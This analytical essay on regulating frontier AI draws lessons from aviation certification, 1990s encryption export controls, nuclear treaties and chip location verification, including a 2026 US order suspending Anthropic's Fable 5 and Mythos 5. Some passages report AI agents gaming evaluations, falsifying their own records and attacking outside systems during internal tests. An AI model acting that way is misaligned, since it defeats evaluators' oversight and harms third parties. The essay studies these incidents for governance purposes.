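If evaluators run 10,000 trials of a model and see no dangerous acts, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 300 dangerous acts daily. To show that the rate was no higher than the 2.2 accidents per million departures that airlines had in 2025, evaluators would need almost 1.4 million trials without a failure.

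Airbus could not have proved such a low rate with 2,600 hours of test flights either. EASA could approve the A350 because engineers know how to calculate when a wing will break and what happens if a pump stops working. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation from a model's weights.

The figures also depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. A wing bends the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but the ExploitGym agents tried to work out how OpenAI would score them and experimented with falsifying their own records. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Evaluators would have to check that a test's record was genuine before interpreting the result.

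A regulator could rely less on tests of each model and more on checks of the developer. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) recommended emphasising criteria that stay useful as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical ones. Aviation regulators similarly certify an airline's operations separately from its aircraft. Without having to predict what a new model would do, an inspector at OpenAI could have asked whether agents in different test environments could reach the same software store, and who would receive an alert if they misused it.

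Cihon and colleagues warn that certification can fail if companies display a certification symbol without changing their practices. ICAO's audits show the same weakness among governments, whose laws have improved faster than their inspections. An AI inspector would therefore need to test a company's alarms as well as read its policy on them.

### Would delegation repeat the 737 MAX problem?

The FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing, and some FAA officials did not know about the late change to MCAS. AI regulators would depend on companies at least as much, because developers have the models, much of the expertise and the computers needed for large-scale testing. Hassabis expects the body he proposes to write its first tests in consultation with developers and later develop its own secret tests.

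METR's investigation shows that an outsider can start with an incomplete picture even when a company cooperates. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI provided 1,196, selected to cover the agents that had used the main message board. Until their last visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent, a mistake that an evaluator with two days and one set of files would not have caught.

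Independent evaluators improve on Boeing's arrangement because they do not work for the manufacturer. But if developers choose and pay them, an evaluator known for failing models may lose customers. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and collecting the fees through a common fund. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University would also make evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, Biometric Update reports.

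A late change to the product is the part of the MAX case most likely to recur with AI. After a model's evaluation, a developer might train it further, connect it to new tools or weaken a safeguard that annoys customers. Congress passed a disclosure rule after the MAX crashes. An AI version would make developers report changes to a model's abilities, tools and safeguards, and repeat the relevant tests. Fusco similarly wants regulators to rate a model in the form the company will deploy and to review the rating after updates.

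Embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice such changes but could not stop a release. Amodei's agency could, but it might not hear about the change. The two ideas would work much better together, if the evaluators reported to the agency and the company could not dismiss them.

### Military and internal use

The Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft, and most AI rules have a similar gap. Trager's proposal covers only civilian AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exclusions across its sample. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none. Amodei wants limits on autonomous weapons, including a ban on their domestic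 use, but he would not have his testing agency handle them.

The military exclusion is harder to defend for AI than it was for aircraft in 1944. A military hacking unit can use the same model as a bank's programmers, whereas an air force could not turn an airliner into a modern bomber by changing its instructions. A civilian certificate would show that the developer had passed the tests required for public release, but it would not restrict an army that ran the model without safeguards.

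Rules that apply only at release would also miss much of what happens inside AI companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing internal tests, and OpenAI had never released the model that led them. Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems during evaluations, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Hassabis's review would begin at most 30 days before release, too late to prevent such attacks. Amodei's plan would also require companies to secure the development environment and report incidents, but the power to block would still apply only to deployment.

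Aviation regulators step in before an aircraft is ready for sale. A manufacturer needs permission to fly a prototype, and the regulator can restrict where it flies and who is on board. The AI equivalent would be a permit for testing dangerous abilities, with conditions on network access, monitoring and emergency shutdown. The closest proposal is the scientists' demand that developers first test advanced models without outside connections. A company could use a powerful model for months to design its successor without releasing either one, so a permit would have to cover that work as well as tests of abilities such as hacking.

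## Will controls on AI models and chips fail as encryption controls did?

A permit system for dangerous AI work would need a new law. Export controls were quicker, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to two finished AI models. The department had begun using export controls on encryption in 1996. Those controls mostly collapsed in 2000, so critics expect controls on AI to fail too.

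### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from accessing either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

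The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many requests come from other companies' software, which can automatically send a foreign employee's work to the model.

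The government relaxed the order in two stages.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Government lets selected US organisations use it again |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Still limited to the approved US organisations |

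About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in the first stage, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). As conditions of the second stage, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

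### What the government knew

The Amazon researchers whose findings prompted the order had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the government at first described the problem only verbally, and that the researchers' method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight tested could write the same demonstration code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

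Officials have defended the decision without giving much detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Other departments did not formally review the order, and Kessler said they did not have to.

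Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in showing that the danger was small. Outsiders who have the Amazon report can easily check Anthropic's claim about the other models. If the claim is right, the order denied foreigners nothing they could not get from a free Chinese model. But the government may reasonably have worried that someone would extend the method to reach more of Mythos 5's abilities, and a test of the original examples cannot rule that out.

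### Is using a model an export?

The government relied on two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither power easily covers these controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that there was no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to restrict all foreigners.

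A deeper problem is that nothing obviously leaves the country when a foreigner uses Fable 5. The user sends a question and gets an answer over the internet, while the weights stay on computers Anthropic controls. BIS had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

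The government's best reply is that a developer can transfer some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Such reconstruction is also possible but laborious, and the export rules do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

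Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers and, in an argument similar to those in the encryption cases, that the law protects the free flow of information. The government lifted the controls a week later, much as it had changed the encryption rules before the rehearing of Bernstein's case.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

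The Biden administration had tried a more conventional approach in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added model weights to the list of controlled items for the first time. The new category covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The January 2025 AI diffusion rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted private models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. The controls would therefore cover fewer models as the best open-weight model improved, and a foreign company could free its American rivals from them by publishing a strong enough model. The encryption rules of 2000 similarly exempted most source code that was already public.

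The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It did not formally remove most of the rule, including the category for model weights, until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). When the government acted against Fable 5, it therefore still had a rule on weights, which it had said it would not enforce, but no rule on access to a hosted model, which customers use over the internet without receiving the weights.

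Companies can plan for a published rule. But the letter to Anthropic, like the munitions licensing of the 1990s, left a lot to officials' discretion.

### Testing the encryption argument on AI

The case against repeating the encryption controls rests on four claims: the knowledge is already public, copies cost almost nothing, foreign suppliers will provide what Americans are barred from providing, and the controls mainly hurt people trying to protect themselves. All four were largely true of encryption by 2000. Whether they are true of AI depends on what the government is trying to control.

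| Object of control | How someone could copy it | Foreign alternatives | Can a government withdraw it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | By reading it | Many | No |
| Open weights | By downloading a file | Many, especially from China | No |
| Hosted model | By stealing the weights, or imperfectly by distillation | Available, but usually weaker | Yes, within hours |
| Advanced chips | Only with a very advanced factory | Few, and less powerful | Only by recovering them or cutting off support |

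**Public knowledge.** Someone who bought the printed source code of PGP could scan it and soon have a working program. Someone who reads a paper on training a language model still has to pay for the training. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the bill is:

**29,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $2 ≈ $139 million**

This leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Better methods can greatly reduce this cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million, again assuming $2 an hour for each chip and excluding earlier experiments. Published ideas spread as freely as they did in cryptography, but turning them into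 a leading model takes millions of dollars and thousands of chips.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model becomes much more comparable to PGP. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 13 minutes. Running such a model takes a dozen or more high-end chips, which is beyond a home computer but within reach of a small company or a criminal group.

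Hosted models are different because the developer keeps the only copy. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people in one evening, which Zimmermann could not have done with PGP. The encryption precedent is therefore a poor guide to whether the government can enforce a control on a hosted model. In June, however, Anthropic could enforce the order only by cutting off Americans too.

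The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that no border would restrict access to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see this as the start of a pattern. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. In 2026, they accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. Singapore has built its national model on a Chinese open-weight model.

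These figures show that foreign alternatives are popular, but not that they are equally capable. Developers who use OpenRouter can easily switch to a cheaper model, and the figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before the order, so the order may have helped Z.ai market the model but cannot have caused Z.ai to develop it.

How far open-weight models trail depends on the task. Graylin and Rosenwasser place the leading Chinese models at or near the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average across a range of tests. In June 2026, Anthropic found no gap for the tasks in the Amazon report. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. If so, a foreign customer who lost access to Mythos 5 could not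 fully replace it. In encryption, by contrast, a foreign program with a 128-bit key and no programming mistakes was as hard to break by trying every key as an American one.

Export controls left ordinary people with weak encryption while major powers designed their own. The June order also hurt defenders first, because it took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair their software. Organisations outside the United States waited longest to regain access.

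The claim is weaker for AI in general, though. Encryption mostly protects its user, but a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as much as defenders. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all the serious ones. That gives governments a better reason to restrict Mythos 5 than they had to restrict encryption in web browsers.

### Controlling chips, including rented ones

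Chips are the part of AI least like encryption, because hardly anyone can make the best ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the restrictions a failure because Chinese models have since narrowed the gap with American ones. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have done with unlimited American chips.

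A company in China can also rent American chips located in another country. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or about 20 other countries. The rule avoids some of the legal trouble with the Fable order because it applies to chips, which are undoubtedly goods, and regulates what their owners do with them.

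The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, in three years the same chips could take under five months to train a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The limit is strict now but will become less so unless BIS lowers it.

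Data-centre owners have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the owner starts serving restricted customers. BIS now also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and meets reporting requirements. Enforcement will depend heavily on foreign companies' records, which may not show who is behind a shell company.

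### How a chip can prove where it is

Smugglers can buy chips for a permitted country and then move them to China. A location check could reveal this:

1. A trusted server near the chip's declared location sends it a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware, which shows which chip is answering.
3. The server measures how long the answer takes to arrive.
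4. The delay gives a maximum distance, because no signal can travel faster than light.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second. Suppose a server in Singapore gets its answer in two milliseconds:

**200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km**

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Even at the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, the chip could be at most 300 km away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

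Real networks add delays, so a chip in its declared location may also look further away than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the best accuracy is about 20 miles. That is enough to tell Singapore from China but may not be enough close to a border. A thief who extracted the secret key could answer from a different machine. An owner could also disconnect the chip, which would be suspicious but would not show where it had gone. A chip that stays in Malaysia also passes the check even if all its users are in Shanghai.

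### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would accept inspections, written assurances from companies or location signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest to evade and, according to a CSET assessment reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the cheapest. The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached banned users, as Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) note in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

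In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. But it is difficult to argue that the idea is impossible, because on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates location partly from signal delay.

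The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who refuse.

By early December the bill was close to becoming law. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

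The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. It also includes the Match Act. Encryption controls failed when other governments dropped theirs, and the Match Act would address that weakness by pressing allied countries to limit sales of chipmaking machines.

### Is a location check another Clipper chip?

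China objected to chip tracking before the United States had required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to American proposals for tracking and to claims that Nvidia could switch chips off remotely.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against adding any. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning, writing that it had created a central weakness an enemy could exploit and that a built-in "kill switch" would do the same.

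Reber's comparison is persuasive for a kill switch but much less so for a location check. Clipper depended on a store of keys that could unlock private conversations. A location check needs no such store, because the signing key can stay on the chip and the server needs only the matching public key to verify the chip's reply. Someone who broke into the server would learn where chips were, which could help a spy or saboteur, but could not read the data on them.

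The check could still introduce a flaw if Nvidia had to add complicated code with deep access to the chip. The risk would be smaller if the code did only one thing and outside experts could examine it, unlike Clipper's secret cipher.

Foster's next proposal, a bill planned for 2027, is closer to what Reber feared. It would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect, whereas the Chip Security Act would show where a chip is but not disable it. Whoever issued the licences could stop a foreign hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's, and an attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to do the same. The system would concentrate a great deal of power in one place, as an escrow database would.

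As with Clipper, even a simple location check could put off foreign customers, who may not want a chip that reports to an American company. In the 1990s they could choose other encryption, but today they would have to accept less powerful chips. That is a much greater sacrifice, although China already seems willing to make it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that, to build up its own industry, Beijing discouraged its AI developers from buying Nvidia's H200, which outperforms the Chinese chips available to them.

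### Vermeer's warning

Vermeer concluded in 2024 that governments should be cautious about applying the encryption model to AI. He stressed both the difficulty of controlling information and the loss of agreement between the government and everyone else. The government cooperated with academics early on, but companies later felt shut out of decisions that affected their business, and the resulting distrust of the NSA outlasted the export controls.

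He recommends matching the form of governance to the type of AI. Arrangements like those for nuclear technology might suit systems that could cause widespread harm, need large resources and depend on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Frontier training on thousands of chips fits that description. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he looks to genetic engineering, where scientists voluntarily paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. Voluntary restraint suits open-weight models better than export licensing does, because no one can prevent a model's spread once its developer has published it. But it relies on developers in every country agreeing about the danger. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite his country's rules and other scientists' warnings.

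The Fable order repeated the mistake Vermeer describes. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler later told Congress that companies that stayed out of the scheme now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. The threat may well increase participation, but developers who join because of it have less reason to volunteer bad news.

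### Controls as a way to buy time

The best defence of controls on AI starts from the premise that they will eventually fail. Delaying the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s left officials with the same problem in the end, because an enemy who obtained it in 2000 was as hard to spy on as one who had obtained it in 1995.

A delay can have more lasting value with a model like Mythos 5. If defenders use it first to find and repair flaws in an operating system, an attacker who gets an equally good model six months later will find fewer. Project Glasswing is based on this idea, as is the partial restoration of 26 June, which gave Mythos 5 back to organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure while other users waited.

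How much time defenders need depends on how quickly they install security updates. Many of WannaCry's victims had not installed the relevant update two months after its release. If open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading models, well-run companies might be ready before attackers have the same tools, but many hospitals, schools and small firms probably would not be. Restricting chips could lengthen the gap by raising the cost of training a rival model, but only while training still requires thousands of chips.

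Defenders also have to be able to use the delay. During the first two weeks of the June order, nobody outside the government could use Mythos 5 to repair anything, while anyone could still use Kimi K2.7 to look for the flaws described in the Amazon report. A control designed to give defenders time would have kept their access open from the first day, including for trusted hospitals, banks and software companies abroad, because attackers can exploit the same flaws in every country that uses the software.

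## Why did states accept these regimes, and would they accept one for AI?

The US government could force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic is an American company. It has no such power over Chinese developers like Z.ai and DeepSeek, so a rule that covers every leading AI developer needs China's consent. Nuclear inspections and aviation standards also needed the consent of rival governments. In both fields, some governments first proposed going much further and taking the technology out of national hands altogether.

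### Who should own the airliners?

Between the world wars, many Europeans expected bombers to destroy whole cities in the next war. At the World Disarmament Conference in February 1932, the French delegate André Tardieu proposed that the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, should command its own bombers. The League would also control large civil aircraft, since air forces could convert them into bombers. Germany first wanted the same military rights as other countries, and Britain and the United States disliked the idea of an international force.

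Australia and New Zealand revived part of the plan at the Chicago conference of November 1944. They wanted an international body to own and fly the aircraft on the world's main long-distance routes, but won little support. American factories had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft during the war, so the United States expected its airlines to do well in open competition. Britain, which had concentrated on fighters and bombers, also preferred national airlines but wanted an international authority to divide flights among them.

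The delegates never settled that commercial argument, but in just over five weeks they agreed on the Chicago Convention, which left aircraft and airlines under national control and set up common technical standards. Pairs of governments then traded landing rights, beginning with an American-British agreement at Bermuda in February 1946.

States agreed on standards more easily because an international air route needs the cooperation of the countries at both ends. If Britain had refused to recognise American pilots' licences, the United States could have refused British ones, and neither country's airlines could have flown between the two. Governments also had some experience, since a 1919 convention signed in Paris had created a commission to set rules for air navigation.

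The Soviet Union withdrew its delegation just before the Chicago conference and did not join ICAO until 1970. Its absence did little harm to anyone else, because an airline flying from New York to London did not need Soviet permission. A major power's absence would be a bigger problem for an AI safety regime, because an agent that escapes from a data centre in one country can attack computers in another.

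### The plan to own the atom

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, published a plan for atomic energy. Consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries. A government could run an apparently peaceful plant for years and switch to making bombs when it chose, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions.

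The Acheson-Lilienthal plan avoided this problem through ownership:

1. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium.
2. Governments could carry out only the less dangerous work, such as research with small reactors, under licence from the authority.
3. Any mine or enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its owner meant to do with it.
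4. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great lead.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946, warning delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place.

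Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments ban and destroy nuclear weapons before agreeing on controls. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet Union objected to the American plan mainly because it bypassed the Soviet veto, denied the country a bomb of its own and required inspections. On 25 December 1946 Soviet scientists started their first reactor. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet cooperation, and by 1948 the talks were deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested a bomb the following year.

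Waqar Zaidi, a historian who has studied both campaigns for international ownership, examined the atomic one with Allan Dafoe. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), they draw lessons from the years 1944 to 1951 for other powerful technologies. They find that an extreme danger can win broad support for radical plans, but that the support may be thin and cynical. According to Hatz, they attribute its loss to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. For example, in August 1946, while the UN was still discussing an international authority, Congress passed a law that stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain.

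Whether a country was ahead or behind also affected what it would accept. The United States rejected internationally owned airlines when it expected to dominate the market. The Soviet Union rejected international ownership of atomic energy because it was behind and the plan would have kept it there. Hatz reports a similar conclusion from a 2025 RAND study of nuclear history by Boudreaux and colleagues, which found that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

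### Reactors in exchange for inspections

President Eisenhower proposed a more limited plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN on 8 December 1953. He acknowledged that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone", as quoted in The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025). He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. Governments would keep their nuclear industries, and the nuclear powers would keep their bombs.

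The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pointed out in 1954 that power reactors also make plutonium, so the plan could spread the means to build weapons. Inspections were meant to address that danger. India's representative, Homi Bhabha, objected that inspections would fall on countries that needed outside help but not on the nuclear powers. Governments nevertheless approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957.

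The new agency never became the large uranium bank that Eisenhower had described. Countries mostly bought reactors and fuel directly from the United States or another supplier. But suppliers could make inspections a condition of sale, and during the 1960s the United States transferred many of its own inspections to the IAEA.

These inspections covered only what a supplier had sold, so they did not stop a government from building a bomb with its own equipment. American officials expected several to do so. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought in 1963 that eight more countries, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, might have nuclear weapons within ten years. Washington and Moscow both wanted to prevent this, because neither wanted its smaller allies to be able to start a nuclear war. Soviet leaders particularly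 feared a West German bomb.

Serious talks on a treaty began in Geneva in 1965. They moved faster after the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germany would have taken part. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts, but left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it.

Other governments then bargained over the terms. West Germany, Italy and Japan had large civilian industries and did not want inspectors in their plants while their American competitors had none. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to the IAEA as well, the first of the voluntary offers that the five recognised nuclear powers still make. His offer removed part of the commercial objection while giving up very little military secrecy.

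The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

### Was it a fair bargain?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967. India calls this discriminatory and has never joined. Members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. They had some leverage at first, because the treaty was due to last only 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

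Critics also say the exchange spread nuclear know-how. The strongest example is India's nuclear test of May 1974. India got the plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. This happened outside the treaty, but under the policy of sharing reactors that began with Atoms for Peace.

Supplying technology also gave governments something to withhold. South Korea agreed to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, when it was secretly working towards a bomb. The United States threatened South Korea's nuclear power programme and the military alliance it relied on, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. India depended less on any one supplier and was harder to stop. The main suppliers responded to India's nuclear test by agreeing on common export rules, so that a buyer could not go to the supplier with the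 loosest conditions.

Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no interest in a bomb and gained from their neighbours' promise not to build one. Others relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Access to reactors cannot explain why nearly every country joined, since most members have never had a nuclear power station. For many members, their neighbours' restraint was probably worth more than the technology, though people who propose a similar bargain for AI often concentrate on the technology that poor countries would receive.

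### How long agreement took

Governments needed almost 25 years to get from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some narrower agreements came much faster.

| Agreement | Starting point | In force or in use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention | Conference opens, November 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 5 months |
| IAEA statute | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
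| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Geneva talks, 1965 | March 1970 | About 5 years |
| Washington-Moscow hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months |
| Convention on reporting nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |

The two fastest agreements followed a crisis and required governments only to communicate, not to admit inspectors or give up any weapons.

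If the compute needed for a forbidden training run keeps falling, governments creating an AI agency will face a deadline that the IAEA's founders did not. Even if they created the agency as quickly as the IAEA, a run that takes about 29,000 chips today would take only about 550 by the time it opened, assuming the compute needed fell threefold a year. If it fell sixfold a year, the run would take fewer than 50.

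### What would have to be true of AI?

Agreement was easier in the earlier cases because governments had a common fear or stood to gain together, the leading powers had their own reasons to want a deal, members could withhold something valuable from outsiders, and inspections did not expose too many secrets.

| | Nuclear inspections | Aviation standards | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear or gain | Nuclear war; neighbours with bombs | Flights that can land abroad | Fear of AI escaping control, but no agreement on how likely it is |
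| Interest of the leading powers | Fewer nuclear-armed countries | Access to foreign routes | Avoiding accidents, while each tries to lead |
| Benefit to withhold | Reactors, fuel, military protection | Airspace and landing rights | Advanced chips and the best hosted models |
| Secrets at risk | Mostly limited to nuclear plants | Few, because military aircraft are exempt | Model weights, customers' data, military uses |

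Fear is the hardest of these to compare. After Hiroshima, nobody needed convincing that an atomic bomb worked. Many of the works that Hatz reviewed note that governments have no similar consensus about AI. The 2026 attacks by AI agents have given governments something concrete to worry about, but the damage was small compared with that of an atomic bomb.

Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, think the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each was vulnerable to the other's weapons. They expect no comparable deal on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means and see a benefit in mutual restraint. This argument is persuasive for a treaty limiting the most advanced models, but it applies less to an accident hotline, which is useful even to a government that thinks it is winning.

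The superpowers also had an incentive to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it restricted other countries much more than it restricted them. That incentive is weaker for AI. Washington and Beijing might want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or small hostile states. But many of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, and Xi Jinping has made this part of his foreign policy. China would have to change that policy before it could join the United States in limiting who gets the models.

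"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, adapts Eisenhower's bargain. In Hatz's summary, member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of essential inputs, chiefly chips, to countries that stayed out. This gives outsiders a reason to join, and the restriction would be easier to apply than a ban on software because there are few chipmakers.

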